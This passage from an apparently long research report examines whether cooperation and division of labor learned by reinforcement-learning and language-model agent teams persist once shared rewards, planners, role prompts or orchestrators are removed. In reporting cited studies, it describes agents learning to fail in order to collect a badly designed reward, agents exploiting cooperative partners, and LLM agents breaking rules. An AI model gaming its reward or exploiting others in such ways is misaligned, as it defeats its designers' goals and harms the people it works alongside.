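The weights have also adapted to this support. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company trains its models with preserved reasoning and condensed conversations. Turning these features on raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but the standard harness removes support the model had throughout its training, so a low score there may reflect dependence on that support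 as well as a lack of ability.

Context distillation could not simply move this memory into the weights, because the prompt has to exist before training and the facts the model needs in a new game arise only during play. Training could make a model better at deciding which facts to write down, but the notes would still have to be stored outside the model.

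## Does learned cooperation survive the removal of a shared reward?

Cooperation that AI agents learn under a shared reward should survive the reward's removal if each agent does better for itself by cooperating once most others do. In the clearest test so far, researchers switched off an outside incentive while two simple agents kept learning. Mutual cooperation stayed above 99% in one game and fell below 1% in another. Few researchers have run such a test, and recent work with language models has mostly trained cooperation without then removing what produced it.

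### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called a reward and adjusts its behavior so that actions with higher rewards become more likely. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, so the best action for one can change as the others learn. If their policies stop changing, they have often reached a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own.

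*SocialJax* (2025), a set of test environments, distinguishes an individual reward, which depends on each agent's own result, from a common reward (the shared reward discussed here), which gives every agent the same amount, typically the group's total. Using the average instead of the total doesn't change which action is best, as long as the number of agents is fixed.

To test whether cooperation survives without the shared reward, a developer has to switch the agents to individual rewards and let them keep learning. If she freezes their policies when the shared reward ends, they will keep cooperating with each other, just as a distilled model keeps its behavior until someone trains it further.

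### A stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma

The first game is a stag hunt, in which two players each choose between hunting a stag, which requires both of them, and catching a hare alone. The second is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, which Peysakhovich and Rand's participants also played, though with different payoffs. The table shows what happens when a developer replaces each player's own payoff with the average of both players' payoffs.

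| Choices | Players' own payoffs | Payoff to each under the shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 4 and 4 | 4 |
| One hunts stag, one catches a hare | 0 and 3 | 1.5 |
| Both catch hares | 3 and 3 | 3 |
| Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 3 |
| One cooperates, one defects | 0 and 5 | 2.5 |
| Both defect | 1 and 1 | 1 |

Suppose players in a large population meet at random and a share p of them hunt stag. With individual rewards, a stag hunter earns 4p on average and a hare hunter always earns 3, so hunting stag earns more only if p is above 0.75. Under the shared reward, a stag hunter earns 4p + 1.5(1 − p) on average and a hare hunter earns 1.5p + 3(1 − p), so hunting stag is the better choice if p is above 0.375.

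If half the population hunts stag at the start, everyone ends up hunting hares under individual rewards and stag under the shared reward. If the developer restores individual rewards once 70% hunt stag, the population goes back to hares. If she waits until 80%, stag hunting keeps spreading without the shared reward. The shared reward does not meet every condition for endogenization that Doulcier and colleagues set out, because hunting hares remains stable under it. A population that starts with fewer than 37.5% stag hunters needs some other push toward stag hunting, such as random experimentation.

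She could also withdraw the reward gradually. If each player's reward weights the partner's payoff by α and its own by 1 − α, the share of stag hunters needed is 0.75(1 − α). Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.25 raises this threshold from 0.375 to about 0.56. Gradual withdrawal works as long as the share of stag hunters stays above the rising threshold.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shared reward makes cooperating better against either kind of partner (3 against 2.5, and 2.5 against 1), while individual rewards make defecting better against either kind (5 against 3, and 1 against 0). After the shared reward is removed, defection therefore spreads even if everyone cooperates at first, and a longer period of sharing can't prevent this. Permanent partial sharing can prevent it, because cooperation remains the better choice against every partner while α, the weight on the partner's reward, is above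 0.4. A developer who started at 0.5 could therefore remove a little of the support but not all of it. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) examines the same trade-off in games with many steps, to find the largest share of its own reward that an agent can keep before the group does worse.

### When players meet again

Repeated play can give the prisoner's dilemma a cooperative equilibrium without any shared reward. Suppose the same pair plays another round with probability δ, and each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Continued cooperation has an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). Defecting now earns 5 in this round and 1 in every later one, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ is 0.5 or more.

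Constant defection is also an equilibrium, so the repeated game resembles a stag hunt. When δ is 0.8, players who cooperate until they meet defection do better than constant defectors once they make up more than a seventh of the population. A shared reward could raise their share above that level.

But it may also train away the retaliation that the cooperative equilibrium depends on. Under the averaged payoffs, a player who cooperates with a defector earns 2.5, and one who retaliates earns 1, so agents may learn to cooperate unconditionally. Once individual rewards return, the first agent to try defecting against such partners earns 5 in every round, because they have not learned to retaliate. Whether cooperation survives in repeated games depends on what the agents learned to do when a partner defects, which training among reliable cooperators rarely reveals.

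### Extra rewards that leave the equilibria unchanged

Developers often add temporary rewards to speed up learning, a practice known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that never changes which policy is best for a single agent. The developer assigns a number, the potential Φ(s), to every state s of the environment. An agent that moves from state s to state s′ receives

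F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much the agent values later rewards. When we add up these extra rewards over a whole course of play, with the same discounting, every potential except the first cancels out. The total is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This total is the same for every policy, so the extra rewards cannot make one policy better than another.

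Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping rewards also leave the Nash equilibria unchanged when several agents learn together. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, added that no other reward based on transitions between states guarantees this for every game. A reward of another form may still leave the equilibria of a particular game unchanged.

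Devlin and Kudenko tried this in a small game. One agent chooses between a safe route with a reward of 9 and a risky route, where the two agents gain 10 if they pick matching actions and lose 10 if they don't. One set of agents received potential-based rewards that encouraged matching. Another set received extra rewards of a different form, 10 for entering the risky route and 30 for failing to match. The table leaves out a bonus of 5 that the second set received on every route, and assumes a potential of zero when play ends.

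| What the agents do | Reward from the game | Potential-based reward added | Total | Other reward added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the risky route and match | 10 | 5 + 5 − 15 = −5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Take the risky route and fail to match | −10 | 5 − 10 + 0 = −5 | −15 | 10 + 30 = 40 | 30 |
| Take the safe route | 9 | −5 + 0 + 0 = −5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |

The potential-based reward preserves the order of the outcomes. The other reward makes failure the highest-scoring outcome, and the agents that received it learned to fail.

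Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Without it, they learned to match in 72 of 100 runs. They always matched when the potentials encouraged matching, and always settled on the safe route when the potentials encouraged failing to match. Devlin and Kudenko also proved that potential-based shaping is equivalent to starting an agent with different estimates of each state's value. The outcome it leads to should therefore remain an equilibrium when the shaping reward ends, though the agents' estimates would then need correcting, which might disturb their choices for a while. Devlin and Kudenko did not test this by switching the reward off.

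The guarantee also holds for potentials that change during learning, so a developer could fade them to zero without changing the equilibria along the way. *MARS-RA* (2026), a method for training cooperating robots, relies on this result because it derives its potentials from repeatedly updated scores of each robot's contribution.

A shared reward is usually not potential-based. A one-shot game has only one state, so a potential-based reward would have to add the same amount whatever the players did. Averaging the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma takes 2.5 from a lone defector, gives 2.5 to a lone cooperator and changes nothing when both act alike. Because these changes depend on the players' actions, they can alter the equilibrium, and here they replace mutual defection with mutual cooperation. Averaging isn't potential-based in the stag hunt either, but both players hunting stag and both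 catching hares remain equilibria. The shared reward changes only how many stag hunters are needed to move from one equilibrium to the other. *ARMS* (2026) proves that equilibria also stay the same in deterministic games when the new rewards are "total order equivalent" to the old ones. Averaging doesn't meet this condition in either game because it changes how the players rank outcomes.

### Switching off the planner

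In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) tested whether learned cooperation survives when its support is removed. Two agents played three different games, and a third agent, the planner, could add to or subtract from their rewards after seeing their actions. The planner adjusted these changes by predicting how they would affect the agents' next learning step. Without a cap, a planner could reproduce a shared reward by giving each player whatever the other earned, but this one was capped at 3 units per player and learned its own scheme.

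A single adjustable number set each agent's probability of cooperating, which began at 25%. The researchers turned the planner off after 4,000 rounds and let the agents learn for 4,000 more. The table gives the probability of mutual cooperation, averaged over ten runs.

| Game | 4,000 rounds without a planner | 4,000 rounds with a planner | 4,000 rounds after it was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
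| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

In the study's stag hunt, each agent got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator got 0 and the defector got 2. An agent therefore does better by cooperating when its partner cooperates more than half the time. Both agents initially cooperated less often than that, but the planner raised their cooperation rates far above half, so they kept cooperating after it was removed.

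The 53.8% figure for chicken probably reflects a continuing decline that would have approached the control's 3.7% with a longer follow-up, rather than partial survival. In this game, defecting scores slightly more than cooperating against a cooperator (3.5 versus 3) but less against a defector (1 versus 2). Mutual cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium, and the stable outcome is for one player to defect and the other to cooperate. The results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 29 points.

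Even in the prisoner's dilemma, agents did not fully revert to defecting. The pair's combined payoff is 2 if both defect, 4 if one cooperates and 6 if both do. After the planner was removed, it averaged 2.60, against 2.02 for agents that never had a planner. This implies that agents still cooperated in about 15% of their choices, mostly with a partner that had gone back to defecting, compared with less than 1% in the control.

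The planner at first rewarded cooperation and later switched to fining defection. Fining became cheaper as defection grew rare, and the planner's payments fell toward zero. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma still collapsed when the threat of fines disappeared, so the low spending did not show that the agents no longer needed the planner. A better measure of dependence would be what happens when an agent defects.

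### Rewards that nobody withdrew

Most other experiments with small agents kept the cooperative reward throughout. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017), an agent's reward included its partner's payoff. The paper proves that giving more weight to the partner's payoff increases the range of starting beliefs that lead both players to hunt stag. Making only one agent prosocial was almost as effective as making both prosocial. Pairs that had already learned to hunt stag reliably would probably continue after a switch to individual rewards, because of the 0.75 threshold.

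Larger groups were harder to shift toward cooperation. When five agents played stag hunts on a star-shaped network, making the central agent prosocial often led the others to cooperate, but a single prosocial agent had little influence when all the agents were connected to each other. In a game where the payoff depended on the lowest effort any agent made, coordination was poor even when all five agents were prosocial, so there would be little cooperation to test after removing the shared reward.

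Some shared rewards also create roles that no agent would take on without them. In Cleanup, agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes agents trained on collective reward. In every solution that scored more than 20 points for the group, at least one agent earned nothing itself. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* likewise found that when agents passed on part of what they earned, one became a full-time cleaner whose reward came from the others' apples. If the sharing stopped, that agent would earn nothing by cleaning and would presumably learn to pick apples, so the group would lose its division of labor as well as some willingness to cooperate.

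Agents could supply the incentives themselves if they learned to reward and punish one another. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021), populations trained this way swung regularly between cooperation and complete defection. An agent gives up some of its own reward to reward others, so each gains by leaving the job to the rest. The researchers stabilized cooperation by encouraging agents that behaved alike to give similar incentives, but this added another outside influence on learning.

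Varying how much agents share rewards during training might prepare them for the end of sharing. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020) put agents on randomly chosen "soft teams" whose members shared rewards to different degrees, and gave each agent only noisy information about those relationships. Agents trained under one fixed degree of sharing can learn to always cooperate, whereas agents trained under many degrees have a reason to learn when cooperating benefits them. That might also make them quicker to stop cooperating once sharing ends.

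### Language models with selfish rewards and selfish partners

Language models enter these games with cooperative habits from their earlier training. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models on their own rewards in three two-player games. One was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the game's name and action labels disguised. In another, players repeatedly divided items they valued differently, and if their claims exceeded the supply, both players' allocations shrank in proportion.

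Suppose two players divide ten hats and ten books. A hat is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, and a book is worth the reverse. If each claims only the items it values more, each earns 100. If both claim everything, each gets half of the hats and half of the books and earns 55. If only one claims everything, its earnings rise to 105 and the other's fall to 50.

In all three games, training on individual rewards drove the models toward the greedy payoffs. This is the nearest language-model equivalent to a removal test, since the models were inclined to cooperate before they trained on selfish rewards. But their cooperative habits came from general training on human text and feedback, not from a shared reward in these games. Piche and colleagues define a version in which each agent's reward is the sum of everyone's payoffs. The missing test is to train a model on that sum first and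 on its own payoff afterward.

Piche and colleagues also paired models with selfish partners. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, cooperated too readily when set to think only briefly, and agents trained on their own rewards exploited it. They then trained models with Advantage Alignment, a method that reinforces an agent's actions that help its partner if the agent has recently done better than expected, and discourages those actions if it has done worse. Agents trained this way tend to return good treatment and punish greed.

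A fixed agent trained this way was not exploited by a selfish agent that kept learning against it, and it steered such opponents toward cooperation. The method needs information about the partner's rewards only during training, so the agent had lost part of its original support. The test shows that the learned strategy withstands a selfish partner, but because the agent's weights were fixed, it does not show whether the strategy would withstand further training on the agent's own payoffs.

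Developers can also teach a preference directly. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples from a prisoner's dilemma in which players move in turn. One version learned to act from self-interest, and another to give equal weight to self-interest and a moral concern based on Kant's ethics. This method leaves no continuing reward to withdraw, so testing whether the moral preference persists would require training that version further on individual payoffs.

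Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) used a shared reward on a much larger scale in *Avalon-M1*. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to run groups of up to nine agents, and every token an agent produced received credit for the group's result. In separate tests, cooperation did not improve uniformly over training, and it varied with the incentives and enforcement in each situation. This fits better with agents having learned when cooperation benefits them than with their having acquired a general willingness to cooperate.

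The agents in these groups all have the same weights, but under individual rewards they could still learn to exploit one another, because the training update would credit each copy only with what it earned. The setup attaches rewards to particular actions, so the researchers could reward each agent separately and make the same three-way comparison as Bourrat's simulation, with groups that lose the shared reward, keep it or never have it. Adding a few separately trained selfish agents to each group would help to distinguish lasting cooperation from inertia.

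## Would a team of AI agents keep its organization after developers stop selecting for it?

A team of AI agents would keep its organization as long as nobody changed its models, instructions or code, because nothing in such a team varies on its own. The outcome is harder to predict when developers train the models for other purposes, when the program that coordinates the agents stops, or when users copy the team and adapt it to their own needs. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a division of labor based on instructions can disappear when the instructions are removed. A division of labor trained into the weights may work only while each agent keeps the position it was trained for.

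### Five places that can hold a team's organization

Suppose a developer builds a software team in which one agent plans, one writes code and one tests it. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) describes a setup for such a team in which a single configuration file lists each agent's model, role, tools, first tasks and links to other agents. A program called an orchestrator reads the file, runs the agents in a loop and manages their tasks and messages. The agents also share a workspace, where their joint work accumulates.

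| Where the organization is | How someone could remove it | What would probably follow |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Train the models on other goals, or replace them | The agents keep their habits until the new training penalizes or accidentally overwrites them |
| Role prompts | Delete the instructions | The roles disappear with the next response, unless the weights or earlier messages also support them |
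| Orchestration code | Turn off the program that passes messages and assigns turns | The team stops working unless the agents can reach one another and agree on turns |
| Shared memory | Erase the notes, task lists and decisions | The agents lose their past agreements and have to make new ones |
| Choice of which teams to copy | Copy teams at random, or let users copy whichever they like | Existing teams stay the same, while later copies move toward what users want |

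An agent's role can be set in several places at once. After someone deletes its role prompt, an agent might keep testing code because the task list still names it as the tester, or because the orchestrator sends it only finished code. Context distillation can also move a role from the prompt into the weights.

Copying can change a population of teams even if no team changes after setup. Suppose that 10% of users who copy a team drop its tester to save money, and nobody puts one back. After ten rounds of copying, 35% of the teams still have a tester. If users also copy the cheaper teams 20% more often, the share after ten rounds is only 15%.

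### Deleting roles and hierarchy

In *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026), researchers deleted the instructions that assigned roles to a team of agents solving mathematics problems, but kept the agents, turn order, budget and grading the same. Every agent offered its own final answer in at most 12% of first rounds with roles, and in at least 84.6% without them for each of the three models tested. Most of the change came from the planning agent, which seldom gave an answer when it had a role and nearly always did when it had none.

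But the new prompt also asked every agent for its current best answer, so the experiment added a push toward identical behavior, much as growing yeast on agar added a penalty for clustering. The roles also hadn't made the team's first answers more accurate.

Removing a role can test whether an agent has internalized it only if the role affected the agent's work in the first place. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) reports that giving GPT-4o-mini a professional title did not improve its work compared with giving it no role. If someone removed the title and the score stayed the same, they might wrongly conclude that the agent had internalized the role.

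Training can make roles matter much more. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) reports on a team with one agent that uses tools and another that writes code:

| Setup | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 5% |
| Two agents trained separately, then combined | 16% |
| Two agents trained together | 96% |
| The agents trained together, with their positions swapped | 6% |

Joint training put a division of labor into the weights, but something outside the weights still had to put each agent in the right position. Roles written in a prompt may be easier to move. *ExRole* (2026) grouped records of agents' actions into typical patterns and turned these into role instructions. The roles still influenced behavior when given to other agents or used at other turns. To separate the effect of a role's content from the effect of having any role prompt, the study also tested teams with no roles, handwritten roles, random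 roles and shuffled roles.

Agents can also divide labor without role labels. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained seven agents built on a small language model to play Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if someone cleans the river. All seven used the same frozen model, but each had its own adapter, a small set of additional trainable weights. Every agent's reward was the team's total number of apples. The agents specialized as cleaners and eaters and collected about 93 apples per game, while a team that shared one adapter collected almost none. The shared adapter occasionally learned one role but couldn't maintain both.

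Those roles are in the weights, but as with the Cleanup agents described earlier, the cleaners would presumably become eaters if each agent were trained further with only the apples it ate as its reward. The agents also had a menu that listed only feasible actions and a program that carried out the chosen one. Agents trained to pick single moves instead never scored, but agents that wrote out whole actions without a menu still collected about 60 apples per game. These results don't show whether agents trained with the menu could later do without it.

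A team that loses its orchestrator might instead build a new organization. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) reports that groups of agents without assigned roles invented their own, formed shallow hierarchies and did 14% better than groups with designed hierarchies. This required a capable model and a suitable communication protocol, and with a weak model the designed hierarchy did better. The groups had never had an outside structure, so the study did not test whether agents can reorganize after losing one. A team that did reorganize would resemble ants digging a new nest, and its new arrangement might differ from the old one.

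### Rules after the enforcer leaves

Developers can also organize agents through rules and punishment. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) simulated ten agents harvesting a shared, renewable resource. An agent could give up some of its own payoff to punish another that took more than the group's limit. When the researchers turned off punishment at step 15, cooperation collapsed, and the resource ran out sooner than in runs that kept punishment.

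These agents were simple programs that followed fixed rules and imitated more successful peers. In the same study's experiments with language models, groups that started without any way to vote on a common norm or learn from others' results lasted about 16 rounds, against an overall average of 21. This does not show whether a norm outlasts its support, because these groups never had a norm to keep. The program also sent the winning norm to every agent in each round, so a removal test would have to stop the punishment and the reminders separately.

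Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, studied language-model agents in a simulated town. During a fire, eight agents had to escape through an intersection with a red light. Without traffic officers, agents based on GPT-4o broke the rule in 81% of their decisions. When an officer told them to hold back, they complied 94% of the time. The next day, with no fire, commuters broke traffic rules in 4% to 9% of decisions, about the same as after a fire without officers. Yehia and colleagues conclude that the officers' effect did not persist, but elsewhere in the paper they say the deterrent lasts after enforcement ends.

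Neither claim follows from these figures. Commuters had little reason to break rules on the second day, so violations would have been rare whether or not the officers had a lasting effect. A proper test would compare a second fire in this town, without officers, with a second fire in a town that never had them.

Sanctions may not make some agents more cooperative. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a punishment option raised people's final contributions in a public goods game by about 12 tokens but lowered those of language-model agents by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Removing punishment from such a group could not show whether cooperation had become internal, because punishment had never increased it.

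*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) adds that agents behaving alike is weak evidence of a norm, because a norm also involves expectations about what others do and approve of. Agents that avoid overfishing only because their prompts forbid it may start once someone deletes the rule, while agents that expect the others to disapprove may still hold back. An experimenter can ask agents about these expectations before and after removing a rule, and check whether their answers predict their behavior.

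### Telling a team from agents working side by side

A team can score well without being organized. In one of Mao and Perrault's cooking games, each of two agents could make soup alone. The trained pair delivered about seven soups per game, but one agent did the work while the other stood idle. Their control was a kitchen in which neither agent could finish a soup without the other, so every delivery required a handoff. In the first kitchen, removing the idle agent would change little, and we could not tell from a stable score whether cooperation had survived.

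Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used a statistical test for coordination. One version compares how well the group's present state predicts its next state with how well each member alone predicts it:

S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next)

Here V is a measure of the whole group, Xₖ is what agent k does, and I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the group's result is always the same in the next round as in this one. Three invented cases show how the score behaves:

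| What determines the result | Information from the group, in bits | Information from each agent alone, in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's choice, while the other idles | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| Both agents' choices, which are always identical | 1 | 1 and 1 | −1 |
| Whether the two choices differ | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 |

This score has a weakness in the middle case, where agents that align perfectly look worse than an agent working alone. Riedl therefore also used other measures. He shuffled the data to break either the link between agents and their behavior or the timing between agents, and checked whether the apparent coordination remained.

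In his main experiment, ten GPT-4.1 agents each guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. They could not see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. He ran 200 groups in each of three conditions: plain instructions, a different persona for each agent, and personas plus an instruction to think about what the others might do. Success rates did not differ significantly among the conditions, but only the last produced a stable link between the behavior of several agents and the group's next error. When groups were tested individually with the formula above, only about 3.5% passed the usual 5% significance threshold, no more than chance would produce, so the evidence for coordination on that measure comes from pooling hundreds of groups.

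All the groups had the same fixed weights, so if the additional instruction were deleted before a new game, the group would return to whatever the personas alone produced. Deleting it partway through a game would be more informative, because agents respond to the record of earlier rounds and might continue in roles that this record supports.

### Rainey's two proposals about humans and AI

In 2023, Rainey applied the theory of scaffolding to collectives made of humans and AI. Under this proposal, a law would require everyone to have an AI device and parents to copy its contents to their children's devices. Children would inherit their parents' genes along with the algorithms that their parents' use had shaped, and so the particular way in which a person and an AI affect each other's success. Selection could then act on the pair. Rainey expects the partners to become more dependent on each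 other until the law is no longer necessary.

Dependence might not be enough for that. If the law lapsed, children who could not manage without an AI would still need one, but it wouldn't have to be a copy of their parents'. People would stay paired with AIs, but the resemblance between parent and child pairs would fade.

In 2026, Rainey, in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, considered new individuals that form when a lineage produces a component and later incorporates it. He distinguishes three routes for humans and AI:

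| Route | What has to be heritable |
|---|---|
| Developers keep retraining a lasting AI system that has no offspring | Nothing passes on at the level of the pair, so the system only changes the conditions under which humans evolve |
| AI systems reproduce and vary as lineages of their own | The AI's traits, along with a reliable association with humans |
| Children receive AI from their parents as part of their upbringing | The association itself, including the algorithms, settings and information that the parents' use has shaped |

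Rainey's closest example to a team of agents is a firm. Firms compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If a firm's routines, knowledge, training methods and decision structures were in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit new people. The new firm would resemble its parent, and market competition could select among such lineages. Rainey also warns that if humans and AI became a single individual, humans might not be in charge of it. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion, the part of the cell that supplies energy, lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus. Rainey does not predict such a transition, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026).

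### Where the biological comparison fails

Many biological collectives aren't copied as reliably as software is. Rainey describes a laboratory experiment related to the droplet model, with red and green bacteria in 60 wells. Every 48 hours, researchers used 30 of the communities to start the next 60. When they chose at random, the faster-growing green cells had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they chose the communities closest to an equal mix, both colors survived. Every copy of an AI team's configuration file lists the same planner and tester, so copying doesn't change the team's roles. But selection can't favor one exact copy over another until someone edits or retrains them.

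Developers can also plan ahead and change every role and message rule in one edit, whereas the population in the model of coordinated cells could not cross the fitness valley by small mutations. They can restore a lost trait from a backup, so it need not evolve again. They may also keep a component that is useless now because they expect to need it later.

Most teams are never copied. A developer may assemble one for a single job and delete it afterward, so it makes little sense to ask how many generations its organization lasted. When a developer copies a successful team, she supplies the variation, the standard of success and the means of reproduction. Such teams are at most Darwinian-like in Bourrat's terms. The comparison with Darwinian evolution is closer when training continues, because learning then changes the weights in small steps toward whatever earns reward. It is also closer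 when many users copy and modify teams without a common plan.

### An experiment that would decide the question

An experimenter could train teams with role prompts, an orchestrator and a shared reward, keeping the best teams in each round, until all of them reliably divided their work. She would then make several identical copies of each team and treat each copy differently:

| Treatment after copying | What the comparison would show |
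|---|---|
| Keep every support and continue training | How much the organization changes without any removal |
| Remove the role prompts and orchestrator, and freeze the weights | What the weights can do before any further learning |
| Remove the same supports and train each agent on its own reward | Whether the organization withstands selfish learning |
| Remove the same supports and train the agents on unrelated tasks | Whether the organization disappears by accident |
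| Let users with other aims copy and edit the team | Whether the organization survives a change in who selects |

She would also need teams that never had the supports but received the same later training. In some copies, she should remove each support by itself, so that she can tell which one mattered.

The task has to require at least two agents, as in the kitchen that forces handoffs. It should also come in two versions. In the first, an agent does better by doing its part as long as the others do theirs, as in the stag hunt, where cooperation outlasted the planner. In the second, an agent always gains by leaving the work to others. If the theory is right, organization should survive under individual rewards only in the first version.

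A team might keep its organization through further training only because no agent ever tried anything else. The experimenter should therefore replace one agent in some teams with a selfish one and let all the agents keep learning. She should also swap agents between positions and between teams, test each agent alone, and use random and shuffled role prompts. Measuring coordination would show whether a team with a steady score still worked together.

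Training results vary a lot between runs. With one of Mao and Perrault's models, Cleanup teams collected 106 apples on average, with a standard deviation of 51 across five runs. With that much variation, an experiment would need about 16 teams per treatment to detect a drop by half. The follow-up should last several times as long as it takes teams that never had the supports to settle into stable behavior.

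If the division of labor lasted under individual rewards, withstood selfish newcomers and did not appear in teams that never had the scaffold, the organization would have become internal. If it also appeared in those teams, the scaffold was not needed to produce it. If the scaffolded teams lost it, the experimenter could restore the scaffold and measure whether they reorganized faster than the first time, as reverted yeast generally did when selection for settling resumed.
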